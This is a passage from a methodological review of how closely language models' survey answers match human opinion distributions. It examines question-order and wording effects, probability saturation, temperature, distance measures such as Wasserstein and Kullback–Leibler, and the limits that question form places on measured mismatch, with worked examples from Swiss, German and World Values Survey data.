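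They then measured the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's answers within groups defined by sex, race and ideology. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance was 14.7 points with separate prompts and 13.6 with the whole list in one prompt. Asking the questions in sequence gave a closer match than separate prompts for nine of the ten models, and asking them all in one prompt did so for eight. The distance fell most for Llama 3.2 1B, from 27.5 points to about 18.

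Dividing by 100 converts these figures to normalised distances, so the gain for the large Llama model is about 0.01. That is small compared with the 0.11 by which splitting the Swiss list of moral questions changed people's ratings of euthanasia, but the two figures measure different things. The Swiss figure compares two sets of human answers, whereas Kreutner and colleagues report how close the model's answers under each presentation came to a single set of human answers. A model's answers could change a lot between presentations and still be equally far from the human ones. Feelings towards groups may also depend less on the neighbouring questions than moral ratings do.

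Question order had a much larger effect in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which compared eight models with 843 Americans. People rated their support for affordable housing 2 miles from their home and an eighth of a mile from it on a four-point scale, answering the two questions in random order. When the project was closer, support fell by 0.285 points more among homeowners than among renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this result, with a difference of 0.242 points, when playing respondents with a stated political party and housing situation.

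The close match depended on mixing the two orders. The gap between owners and renters changed by 0.367 points depending on which distance came first, which is more than the overall gap. Since half the simulated interviews used each order, Qwen's gap must have been roughly 0.06 when the nearby project came first and 0.43 when the distant one did. Averaging over orders is good practice, but here it combined two results that were far from the human figure into one that was close to it.

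### Models that are almost certain

Many researchers treat the probabilities that a model assigns to the options as its answer distribution, instead of collecting answers. Kang checked whether this works by testing the QQ equality, a pattern in which the share of people who give different answers to two questions is the same whichever question comes first. The test used the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from old American surveys, three were copies of these with the names changed, and five were new.

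Kang first read off the probability of each answer to the opening question. Then he put each possible answer into the conversation in turn, as if the model had given it, and read off the probabilities for the second question. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives the probability of every combination of answers, including those the model would hardly ever produce by itself. Kang repeated this with the questions in the opposite order, and also with the letters A and B swapped between the options.

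For 17 of the 18 pairs, the probabilities were nearly all-or-nothing. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer has a probability above 99% in more than half of the places where he measured it. For eight pairs, he could also tell the model to answer as an average American respondent in the year of the original survey, and seven of those were saturated. This instruction may not be a fair test of whether a model can express disagreement. If 68% of Americans said yes, yes is arguably the right answer for an average American, and a model that gives yes a probability near 100% has followed the prompt.

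The saturated answers were unstable. Question order hardly changed the share of people who gave different answers about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore are honest. For the model, it changed that share by 56 percentage points, and by 92 points in the opposite direction when Kang swapped the answer letters. Four of the 13 question pairs with lettered answers satisfied the equality with one assignment of letters and violated it with the other. Technical faults are an unlikely cause, because the model's actual answers agreed with the probabilities in spot checks.

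In a saturated model, changing a question's form usually either has no effect or flips the answer completely. If reversing the options flips the answer to one question in ten, the average form distance is 0.10. A human population could produce the same average if 10% of people switched answers on every question. Averages over many questions therefore can't show whether a model shifts the way a population does.

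### Why a model's probabilities aren't a population

When 70% of people call divorce justifiable, the other 30% are different people, with their own reasons and usually with related views on other questions. A model's 70% is the chance that a single system will produce a certain token. Asking it repeatedly produces varied answers, but they don't come from different people who disagree with each other.

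The amount of variety also depends on a setting that researchers choose. The temperature, T, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable tokens when it draws an answer. If p_k is the probability of option k at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it becomes

$$p_k(T)=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j} p_j^{1/T}}$$

A model that answers yes 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 does so 77% of the time at 0.7 and 60% of the time at 2. Tjuatja and colleagues used a temperature of 1, while Libovický used 0.7, as did Cai and colleagues. No temperature is the correct one, because nothing in a human population corresponds to temperature. Raising it also has little effect on answers the model gives almost every time. An answer with a probability of 99% at a temperature of 1 still has a probability of 91% at 2.

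Asking the model to answer as different people adds some variety to its answers, but perhaps not enough. In the housing experiment, Qwen 2.5 14B's answers within a group typically had only about a tenth of the variance of people's answers, even at a temperature above zero.

Across repeated runs, models' answers to different questions also don't correlate in the way that people's do. Libovický treated each run through a questionnaire as one respondent and calculated these correlations. The set-up that came closest to the average American answers had correlations that differed from the American ones much more than those of any two countries he compared differed from each other. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, drew 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions from Phi-3, a small model. They either described a demographic group in the prompt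 or trained the model on posts from online forums for that group. The trained version matched the human answer distributions better and the prompted version matched the correlations slightly better, but neither came close to the human correlations.

Post-training, the later stages of training in which developers teach a base model how to respond, may partly cause saturation. Kang lists this as one possible cause but doesn't test it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on survey questions whose majority answers differ between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Across 11 versions of the training data, the share of answers from one group ranged from 0 to 100%.

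When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. When 70% of the training answers came from Democrats, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions. Some of this would happen even if a model had learned the proportions perfectly, because a model that has to pick the most probable answer will always choose one with a 70% probability. But the exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead. It was weakest when training ended with a method that rewards some of the model's own sampled answers over others, and stronger when training ended with a method that raises the probability of a preferred answer over a rejected one.

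### Choosing how the model answers

The match with people also depends on whether a model reasons first, and on whether it gives its most probable text (greedy decoding) or many random draws (sampling). Libovický tried all four combinations on 143 World Values Survey questions. These are the average squared differences from the American averages, with every answer scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

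| Model | Direct, greedy | Direct, sampled | Reasoning, greedy | Reasoning, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

For comparison, the figure is 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. The same Mistral model's answers to the same questions were therefore either about as close to American answers as those of some other Western countries or much further away than Iran's, depending only on how Libovický obtained them.

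Sampling gave a closer match in all eight comparisons. Part of that gain may be simple arithmetic. If X is a single random answer and μ is the human average, then

$$E[(X-\mu)^2]=(E[X]-\mu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X)$$

The left side is the expected squared error of one answer, and the first term on the right is the squared error of the average of many answers. The average's error is never larger, because averaging removes the random variation. Like a human average, it can also fall between two points on the scale, which a single answer can't.

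Reasoning before answering improved the match for three of the four models when Libovický sampled the answers, but made it much worse for Mistral and Qwen with greedy decoding. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent benefit from reasoning in *Survey Response Generation*, which compared eight ways of getting answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated answers to questions about voting and social change in the United States and Germany. But in Liu and colleagues' post-training experiment, models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the mixture of opinions in their training data.

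Reasoning does change individual answers. Cai and colleagues had three models choose an answer either directly or after a brief explanation, and between 20.6% and 35.3% of the answers differed. The explanation doesn't account for all of these differences, because the models sampled their answers randomly and would also have changed some of them if asked for a direct choice twice.

Ahnert and colleagues got the best match to groups' answers when they instead had the models write down a probability for every option, which they call a verbalised distribution. This avoids saturation, since a model that would answer "never" every time can still write that 60% of people say "never". These answers are estimates of what other people think, and on elections they may partly come from published results. To guard against that, Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election, which took place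 after the training data for most of their models had been collected.

They also tested how consistent each method was when the answer list changed. They showed the options in the original or reversed order, with or without letters, and measured agreement across the four versions, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 when the researchers read the probabilities of the first token, a popular shortcut. It was 0.60 for verbalised distributions, 0.74 when the model had to choose one of the listed options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then sorted its own reply into an option. The method that best matched people's answers was therefore not the most consistent.

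### How small and old the models are

Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller or older than the leading ones at the end of 2026:

| Source | Models tested | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues | 43, from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Census questions, other surveys |
| Tjuatja and colleagues | 9, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families | Pew opinion questions |
| Rupprecht and colleagues, first version | 9, up to Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro | World Values Survey |
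| Libovický | 4, with 7 to 9 billion parameters | World Values Survey |
| Ahnert and colleagues | 10, with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Voting and social change |
| Kreutner and colleagues, question presentation | 10, with 1 to 70 billion parameters | Feelings towards groups |
| Cai and colleagues | 8, with 7 to 14 billion parameters | Affordable housing |
| Kang | 1, with 4 billion parameters | Political and social judgments |
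| Liu and colleagues, main experiments | 3, with 7 or 8 billion parameters | Pew opinion questions |

The findings on label bias and on human response biases are the oldest. Saturation has been measured least widely, in a single small model, and Kang doesn't generalise from it to others. The recency result comes from more models. Recency bias declines with size in the Llama family, which suggests that the leading models would be steadier when someone reverses the options or makes a typing error, but this is a guess because those models are well outside the range tested. Greater steadiness also wouldn't rule out saturation, because a model that gives one answer with near certainty can be very steady without reproducing the variety of answers in a population.

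Wedgwood and colleagues used recent models, but their prompts varied whose answer the model should give rather than the wording or order of the survey question. Asking each of their questions several times, and also with the options reversed, would show how much of the older evidence still applies.

### Showing a bias and predicting it

The experiments above mostly measure how a model itself reacts to a change in a question's form, which is separate from its ability to predict how people react. A survey researcher, for example, can know that people who read a list tend to favour the first options without having that tendency. A model might favour the last option because of some regularity in its training text that has nothing to do with tired or hurried respondents, in which case any resemblance to human bias would be a coincidence.

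Tjuatja and colleagues tested whether models that match people's answers also react as people do when a question changes. They found that how well a model reproduced human opinion distributions did not predict whether its answers shifted in the same direction as people's.

To test prediction, a researcher would show a model both versions of a question, describe the survey, and ask it to estimate how each half of the sample answered. The closest evidence concerns survey experiments in general. Cai and colleagues cite work published in 2026 by Ashokkumar and others as showing that models can predict many average effects but may systematically overestimate their size. Using overestimated effects to correct a survey could increase its error. In the 1979 abortion experiment, support fell by 12.6 points. A model that predicted a fall of 30 points would have the direction right, but correcting with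 its prediction would leave an error of 17.4 points, compared with 12.6 points for no correction.

The abortion experiment and the one on "forbid" and "not allow" are in textbooks, so a model may reproduce the results from its training data. New experiments would be better, or obscure ones such as the Swiss test of the justifiable battery. The test should also include plenty of changes that made no difference, such as Pew's comparison of "homosexuality" with "homosexual behavior". Question order rarely matters for ordinary survey questions, so a model that always predicted no effect would be right far more often than one that predicted an effect every time the order changed.

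## How much of the mismatch the form of the question can explain

If researchers compare the same model answers with people who answered a different form of the question, the mismatch can change by no more than the form distance, which is the distance between the two groups' answers. This holds whatever the model answered, so researchers can use a split-ballot experiment to calculate the most that the form could explain, and they don't have to run the model again.

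The limit follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Let M be the model's answer distribution, and let A and B be the human distributions for two forms of the question. Then

$$d(M,A)\le d(M,B)+d(B,A)$$

The same holds with A and B swapped, so

$$|d(M,A)-d(M,B)|\le d(A,B)$$

Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance both obey this rule because they add up absolute differences. For any three numbers m, a and b, |m − a| is at most |m − b| + |b − a|. Applying this to each option's share and adding up the results proves the rule for total variation distance. Doing the same with the running totals of the shares proves it for Wasserstein distance.

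If a model has a mismatch of 0.30 with one form, and the form distance is 0.10, its mismatch with the other form must be between 0.20 and 0.40. The form could account for at most a third of the 0.30, but it could also be making the model look better than the other form would. For a benchmark with many questions, switching forms can change the average mismatch by no more than the average form distance.

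### Measures for which the limit fails

Some researchers measure mismatch with Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the logarithms of the shares:

$$KL(P\parallel Q)=\sum_{k}p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises a model heavily for giving a very low probability to an answer that many people choose. Suppose a model says yes to both forms of a question 99% of the time, while 50% of people say yes to the first form and 60% to the second. The divergence of the human answers from the model's is 2.33 bits with the first form and 1.70 bits with the second. This difference of 0.63 bits is more than twenty times the divergence between the two sets of human answers, which is 0.03 bits. If the model never says no, its divergence is infinite with both forms.

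*Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses this measure for the World Values Survey's abortion question, after collapsing the ten-point scale into "justifiable" and "not justifiable". A form distance does not limit how far such a score could move. Total variation distance, calculated from the same percentages, would solve this problem.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is a milder relative that never exceeds 1. *Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026), which applies it to health surveys, defines it as the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint, M:

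$$JS(P\parallel Q)=\tfrac{1}{2}KL(P\parallel M)+\tfrac{1}{2}KL(Q\parallel M)$$

This measure also violates the rule, but its square root satisfies it. For example, a model might always answer yes when all human respondents answer no to one form of a question and half answer no to the other. The divergence between the model and the respondents falls from 1 on the first form to 0.31 on the second. That change of 0.69 is larger than the divergence between the two human distributions, which is only 0.31. With square roots, the mismatch falls from 1 to 0.56, and the change of 0.44 is within the distance of 0.56 between the human distributions.

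### The average mismatch of recent models

Wedgwood and colleagues used only Wasserstein and total variation distance, so the limit applies to their results. These are the average mismatches for the 101 World Values Survey questions:

| Model | Question only | User is from the country | Model answers as if from the country | Model predicts someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
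| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Gemini's 0.291 covers a smaller share of the questions than the other figures in its column, because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79% of them with that prompt, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

Form could explain all of the lowest figure, 0.270, only if the form distance averaged at least 0.270 across the questions. A few experiments have found distances that large, such as the 0.36 for admitting Communist reporters to the United States, but researchers ran those experiments because they expected a big effect. The Swiss test of the justifiable battery is a better guide to ordinary moral questions because it covered all 15 acts on the list, whether or not anyone expected the answers to change.

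Sobrino Piazza's percentages give an average form distance of 0.026 for the 15 acts, though some of that distance is due to chance. If the World Values Survey questions were equally sensitive to form, a different form would change the average mismatch by less than a tenth. However, the Swiss team changed only which questions people answered together. New wording or a different scale might have had a larger effect.

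The mismatch can also change by much less than the limit. Wedgwood and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved a model's answers from those it gave to the plain English question. By the triangle inequality, the mismatch can't change by more than that distance. Asking GPT-5.4 to predict someone's answer moved its answers by 0.261 on average, but its mismatch fell by only 0.073. Claude's answers moved by 0.209, and its mismatch fell by 0.019. Many of the moves must have been away from the human answers, or past them. If researchers change the question for both people and the model, the limit is the distance the human answers move plus the distance the model's answers move.

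### What a single answer costs

A much larger part of these mismatches comes from comparing one answer with a whole population. Even a model that knew public opinion perfectly couldn't avoid that part.

The single-answer floor is the smallest mismatch possible for a model that gives only one answer. With total variation distance, the best answer is the most popular one, and the floor is the share of people who chose anything else. With Wasserstein distance, the best answer is the median. No more than half of the people are above it and no more than half are below, so moving one step either way brings the answer closer to at most half of them and further from the rest. The floor is then people's average distance from the median, in steps, divided by the number of steps from the lowest answer to the highest.

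The Swiss percentages allow a direct comparison between the floor and the form distance:

| Act | Best single answer, whole list | Single-answer floor | Form distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual sex | 5 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Soft drugs | 3 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Euthanasia | 8 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Abortion | 7 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Homosexuality | 10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Political violence | 1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Accepting a bribe | 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
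| Average of all 15 acts | – | 0.21 | 0.03 |

The average floor is about eight times the average form distance. It is also well over half of every average mismatch that Wedgwood and colleagues report (0.27 to 0.35). Their questions, countries and scales differ from the Swiss ones, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much of their mismatch any single answer would have left. The public survey data would be enough to calculate the exact floor for all 101 questions.

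The floor also affects which models look best. On an issue that divides people, the median is often near the middle of the scale, so a model that avoids taking sides can score well. Wightman and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to answer at the midpoint. On the questions that all ten of their models answered, those two had the highest scores for agreement with Europeans, 0.745 and 0.708. Some of that agreement may be real, but some could come from their tendency to answer at the midpoint.

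Asking a model the same question many times doesn't necessarily make its answers match people's. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026), three models answered a question on the importance of God 100 times for each of 63 demographic groups. The Polish model Bielik, answering as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, chose 5 out of 10 about 90% of the time. Among real men in that group, 37% chose 10 and the other answers were widely spread. The mismatch was 0.365.

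Czolgowski and Iyasele then trained Bielik on the answers that its five worst-matched groups had given to other questions. This reduced the mismatch by 16.8%, but older Chinese people replaced older Americans as the model's worst matches.

### The Swiss euthanasia question

The form of the question and the single-answer floor both affect the mismatch for a model that always rates euthanasia 8. When Swiss respondents rated the whole list, their answers were on average 2.37 steps from 8. Dividing by nine gives a mismatch of 0.263, which is the floor because no other single answer does better. With the split list, the average distance is 2.86 steps and the mismatch is 0.318. The split list therefore raised the mismatch by 0.055, about half the limit of 0.108.

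If the model had picked 6, the best single answer for the split list, its mismatch would have been 0.276 instead of 0.318. So 0.276 of the mismatch comes from giving only one answer, and the remaining 0.042 comes from giving the wrong one.

Other models would react differently to the same change of form:

| The model's answers | Mismatch, whole list | Mismatch, split list | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
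| Always 6 | 0.286 | 0.276 | −0.010 |
| Always 8 | 0.263 | 0.318 | +0.055 |
| Always 10 | 0.361 | 0.469 | +0.108 |
| 10% on every rating | 0.139 | 0.040 | −0.099 |
| Exact copy of the whole-list distribution | 0 | 0.108 | +0.108 |

The model that always answers 10 reaches the limit because the split list moved people's ratings down, and every step down takes a rating further from 10. For a model that answers 8, some of those steps cancel out, because a rating that drops from 10 to 9 gets closer to 8 and one that drops from 7 to 6 gets further away.

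The form of the question can even change which model scores better. A model that always answers 8 scores better than one that always answers 6 if the target is the whole list, but worse if the target is the split list.

The fourth model is the most troubling, because it contains no information about Swiss opinion. It gives every rating the same probability, yet with the whole list its mismatch is about half that of the best single answer. With the split list, its mismatch is 0.040, which would look like an excellent result. Respondents to the split list happened to spread fairly evenly over the scale, and the measure can't distinguish a model that predicted this from one that gives equal probabilities by default.

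Total variation distance would give different results on the same data. A model that always gives the same answer scores poorly on this measure because it gets no credit for being close. For the whole list, the best single answer would be 10, which 23% of people chose, and the lowest possible distance would be 0.77. For the split list, the best answer would be 5, and the lowest possible distance would be 0.82.

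### A forecast for the abortion question

For a yes/no question, a model can avoid the floor by predicting a percentage. Suppose it predicts that 70% of people in every country would allow a married woman who wants no more children to have an abortion. The next table uses percentages from Stark and colleagues to show how far this prediction is from the result in each sample, depending on whether people answered this question before or after the one about a birth defect. A plus sign means the prediction is too high, and rank 1 is the closest match.

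| Sample | Error, question first | Rank | Error, question second | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | −2.7 | 1 | +9.2 | 6 |
| Portugal | +3.6 | 2 | +18.0 | 11 |
| US (Gallup) | +5.0 | 3 | +15.2 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | −6.8 | 4 | +5.9 | 5 |
| Taiwan | −7.3 | 5 | +3.7 | 2 |
| Germany (GESIS) | −7.7 | 6 | +13.1 | 9 |
| Canada | −10.1 | 7 | −2.1 | 1 |
| Germany (GIP) | −10.2 | 8 | +10.4 | 7 |
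| US (TESS) | +13.7 | 9 | +19.2 | 12 |
| Norway | −15.9 | 10 | −5.2 | 3 |
| Iceland | −16.2 | 11 | −5.8 | 4 |
| Denmark | −21.5 | 12 | −11.6 | 8 |
| Sweden | −23.4 | 13 | −20.0 | 13 |
| Japan | +28.8 | 14 | +27.1 | 14 |

The forecast is too low for the German GESIS sample in one question order (77.7% said yes) and too high in the other (56.9%), so a researcher could describe the same model as either more or less restrictive than the German public. For Japan, it is over 25 points too high in both orders. Question order can't explain an error that large, because it changed the Japanese results by less than two points.

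In the other German sample, support fell by more than 20 points, but the size of the mismatch only rose from 10.2 to 10.4 points because the forecast happened to lie about halfway between the two results. A researcher who reported only the size of the mismatch would conclude that question order made no difference.

### Which countries a model is closest to

In the abortion example, the order also changes whose opinions the model matches best, a common question in this research. With one order, the forecast is closest to the Netherlands, Portugal and Gallup's American sample. With the other, it is closest to Canada, Taiwan and Norway, and Portugal drops from second place to eleventh. The rank correlation between the two lists is only 0.27.

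The list of best-matched countries can change even when countries' support in the two orders is highly correlated, as it is here (0.91). A ranking by closeness depends on where each country stands relative to the model, as well as relative to other countries. If support fell by 10 points everywhere, the correlation would be perfect, but a fixed forecast would now be closest to countries that used to be above it.

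Chance affects the rankings too. Each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1 to 2.5 points, so when the question comes first, the forecast isn't detectably closer to Taiwan than to the GESIS sample. Portugal's fall is too large to attribute to chance.

Benchmarks with many questions should be more stable, since errors in different directions partly cancel, but the gaps between countries also shrink. Wightman and colleagues compared 30 countries and found that agreement with ten models was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a difference of 0.09. Countries next to each other in the ranking are therefore only about 0.003 apart on average. A form effect that changed the answers to a few questions in one country but not in the next could easily swap them. To swap Sweden and Bulgaria, the effect would have to be consistent across many questions.

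Even if the form of the question had no effect, sampling would make such rankings uncertain. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates that about a fifth of the variance between societies' averages in its survey is sampling noise. A model whose answers matched every society's true average would have a correlation of only 0.90 with the survey averages.

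### Models that predict whole distributions

Question form can explain a larger share of the mismatch for models that do better. A form distance of 0.03 is small compared with a mismatch of 0.30, but it could account for most of a mismatch of 0.05. The lowest published mismatches come from models that predict the share of people choosing each option, often after training on survey results.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four open models on 3,229 questions from Pew surveys. For each question, the models learned to predict the answers of 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners or Democrats. The test used about 500 Pew questions that were not in the training data, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey. These are the average Wasserstein distances:

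| Method | Pew questions | General Social Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Same share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best untrained model and prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Trained models | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The figures are comparable with the others in this section only if the distance is normalised, which their size suggests it is. The last row is the distance between the original respondents and random samples drawn from them, so it shows the smallest mismatch one could reasonably expect. The training minimised Kullback-Leibler divergence, which pushes a model to cover every common answer, but the limit still applies to the results because Suh and colleagues scored them with Wasserstein distance.

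The trained models' mismatches range from 0.094 to 0.121. A difference in question form could explain between a fifth and just over a quarter of the mismatch if the questions were about as sensitive to form as the 15 Swiss acts were on average. It could explain all or nearly all of the mismatch on questions as sensitive as euthanasia in Switzerland or abortion in Germany. Suh and colleagues project that 25 times as much training data would reduce one model's mismatch to 0.07. The average Swiss form distance would be over a third of that.

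Results for other countries are less impressive. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on country results from the World Values Survey. Training helped, but they call even the best models "far from perfect", especially on questions the models hadn't seen. They advise against using the models to simulate survey results.

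*Aplaud* (2026), which adapts a model to individual users, reports a much lower Wasserstein distance of 0.0097 for a Pew survey on gender and leadership, but 0.1949 for the General Social Survey. The Pew figure is less than a third of the distance between human samples in the table above. That is possible if the model learns from some of a person's answers and then predicts that person's other answers, because the real and simulated respondents are then the same people. This is easier than predicting the answers of a population it has not learned from.

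Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, also started from real respondents. They turned people's answers to some World Values Survey questions into short descriptions, had twelve models answer other questions as each person, and averaged the results for ten countries. This usually worked better than naming the country or listing a person's age and education. The simulated answers were still much less varied than real ones, so Abels and colleagues adjusted the probabilities:

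$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/T}\,e^{\beta r_k}$$

Here p_k is the model's probability for option k, and r_k is that option's number on the scale. Raising the temperature, T, adds variety but would also pull the average answer towards the middle of the scale, so β is chosen to keep the average unchanged.

The adjusted distributions looked much more like the human ones. But the adjustment can't correct an error in the average, and the normalised Wasserstein distance is at least as large as that error. Before the adjustment, the errors in country averages were roughly 0.10 to 0.20 of the scale across models and prompts. These models are therefore no closer to people than the ones Suh and colleagues trained, and most of these errors are several times the typical form distance.

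### One answer or a distribution from the same model

The most direct evidence on the cost of single answers comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They gave models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked for either one answer or a probability for every option. They then combined the results for all respondents and compared them with the human distribution, using Jensen-Shannon divergence:

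| Model | World Values Survey, one answer | World Values Survey, distribution | General Social Survey, one answer | General Social Survey, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.046 | 0.090 | 0.011 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.082 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.293 | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.016 |

The same models came far closer to the human answers about the same people when they could express uncertainty. When they gave single answers, they gave one for each profile, so the gap isn't due to the minimum error that comes from using one answer for a whole population. The models apparently gave similar people the same answer too often. A fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly gave unusable output when asked for distributions on the World Values Survey.

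The square root of the mismatch can be compared with form distances. For the distribution prompt, it is about 0.19 to 0.21 on the World Values Survey and 0.10 to 0.13 on the General Social Survey. The form distance is 0.16 for the Swiss euthanasia question. For the abortion question, it is 0.11 in the American experiment of 1979 and 0.19 in the German GESIS sample. The remaining mismatches are therefore about as large as the effects in well-known order experiments, but larger than most form effects on ordinary questions.

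These mismatches are low for whole populations, but Chen and colleagues found large errors within those populations. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A model can exaggerate the differences between groups in both directions and leave the overall distribution almost unchanged. The World Values Survey figures also combine 63 countries, so a model could be too strict for some and too lenient for others and still have a low mismatch.

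### When the form hides a mismatch

Form effects can account for part of a model's error, but they can also make a poor model look good. A model that predicts 58% support for the married woman's abortion in Germany would miss the GESIS result by about 1 point if the survey asked about a birth defect first, and by almost 20 points if it didn't.

The triangle inequality also gives a minimum for the hidden error. When the distance between the answers to the two forms is larger than a model's mismatch with one form, its mismatch with the other must be at least the difference between those two numbers. The Swiss answers on euthanasia differ by 0.108 between the whole list and the split list, so a model within 0.02 of the whole-list answers must be at least 0.088 from the split-list answers. Predicting the whole-list answers more accurately raises that minimum, up to 0.108 for a perfect match.

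Training on survey results could make this harder to notice. A model that learns from one survey's published percentages may learn the effects of that survey's wording and order along with the opinions. It would then score well on new questions from the same survey, which share many of those features. Suh and colleagues' test on the General Social Survey is useful because a different organisation wrote the questions. The trained models did slightly worse on it than on the Pew questions, but so did the guess that gives every option the same share, which suggests the questions were harder to predict anyway. To isolate the effect of form, researchers would have to test a trained model on both versions of a split-ballot experiment, where the population and its opinions are the same for each version.

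## Which human answer distribution should count as the target

The 2017 Swiss survey produced two answer distributions for euthanasia from the same population, with averages of 6.75 and 5.78. A benchmark could score a model against either one, a mixture of the two, or some opinion that neither questionnaire captured. The right choice depends partly on what people are doing when they rate euthanasia, which survey researchers have disagreed about for decades.

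### A stable attitude plus error

The traditional view is that people already have an attitude and that their answer is an imperfect report of it. Saris and Gallhofer (2007), in *Estimation of the effects of measurement characteristics*, express this in two equations:

$$Y_{ij}=r_{ij}T_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

$$T_{ij}=v_{ij}F_i+m_{ij}M_j$$

Y is the recorded answer on subject i with question format j. F is the person's attitude to the subject. M is how they personally react to the format, such as by avoiding the ends of a scale. Random error, such as ticking the wrong box, is e, and the true score, T, is the answer without it. With standardised variables, r² is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random, and v² is the share of the variation in true scores that comes from the attitude. The question's measurement quality is the product of r² and v².

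Researchers estimate these numbers by asking the same people about several subjects in several formats. *Measurement quality of 67 common social sciences questions across countries and languages* (Poses, Revilla and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to data from the European Social Survey, which often repeated a question about an hour after first asking it. The average quality was 0.65, so 35% of the variation in answers was measurement error. Individual questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.88.

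If that average applied to ratings of euthanasia, people's real attitudes would be about a fifth less spread out than their recorded answers, because the standard deviation would be multiplied by the square root of 0.65, or about 0.81. A model that matched the survey exactly would then reproduce a good deal of error.

This is strong evidence that single answers are noisy, but it doesn't show which form gives the right average. Suppose one wording raises everybody's rating by a point, and nobody was already at 10. The ratings correlate with everything else as before, so reliability and validity stay the same, but the distribution has moved by a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.11. Saris and Gallhofer say they study reliability and validity, not answer distributions.

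Moral questions are also scarce in this research. Only 8 of the 1,023 questions that Saris and Gallhofer analysed belong to their category for norms, rights and policies. In *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions*, Felderer, Repke and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to about 6,200 questions, but most of their experiments come from the European Social Survey and cover topics such as social trust and life satisfaction. They also explicitly assume that reliability and validity are meaningful concepts for opinions, an assumption that critics of the traditional view reject.

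### Do relationships survive a change of form?

If changing a question's form shifts everyone's answers by about the same amount, averages will change but the relationships between variables will stay the same. Survey researchers call this the form-resistant correlation hypothesis. If it holds, benchmark researchers could test whether a model reproduces a pattern, such as religious people rating abortion as less acceptable, without deciding which form gives the right average.

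Stark and colleagues found strong support for the hypothesis when they compared countries. Countries' results in the two question orders correlated at 0.91 for the question about a married woman's abortion and at 0.95 to 0.99 for the other three questions. But such correlations will be high whenever the differences between countries are much larger than the effect of question order, and they don't show that relationships hold among individuals.

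The evidence on individuals is mixed. In the 1984 experiment with the card of children's qualities, reversing the list did not change the main contrast between people who value obedience and people who value judgment and curiosity. But the correlation between income and valuing obedience was −0.27 with the usual card and −0.46 with the reversed one, a difference just short of statistical significance. Rating and ranking the qualities also produced different correlations. *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) traced this to people who rate every quality alike. In the Swiss experiment, splitting the list weakened the correlation between ratings of euthanasia and abortion, perhaps partly because people answered on separate days.

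Libovický has already scored models on how their answers to different questions correlate. He ran the whole questionnaire in a single conversation and treated each run as one respondent. On his measure, the correlations of any two countries differ by 0.64 to 0.95. In the set-up that came closest to American averages, Mistral's correlations differed from the American ones by 1.62. Across all the set-ups, those that matched the averages better tended to match the correlations worse.

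A target made of correlations tests something that averages miss, and it is probably less sensitive to how the questions are asked. But it can't replace the averages, because a model that rated every act two points too strictly could still match the correlations perfectly.

### Answers built on the spot

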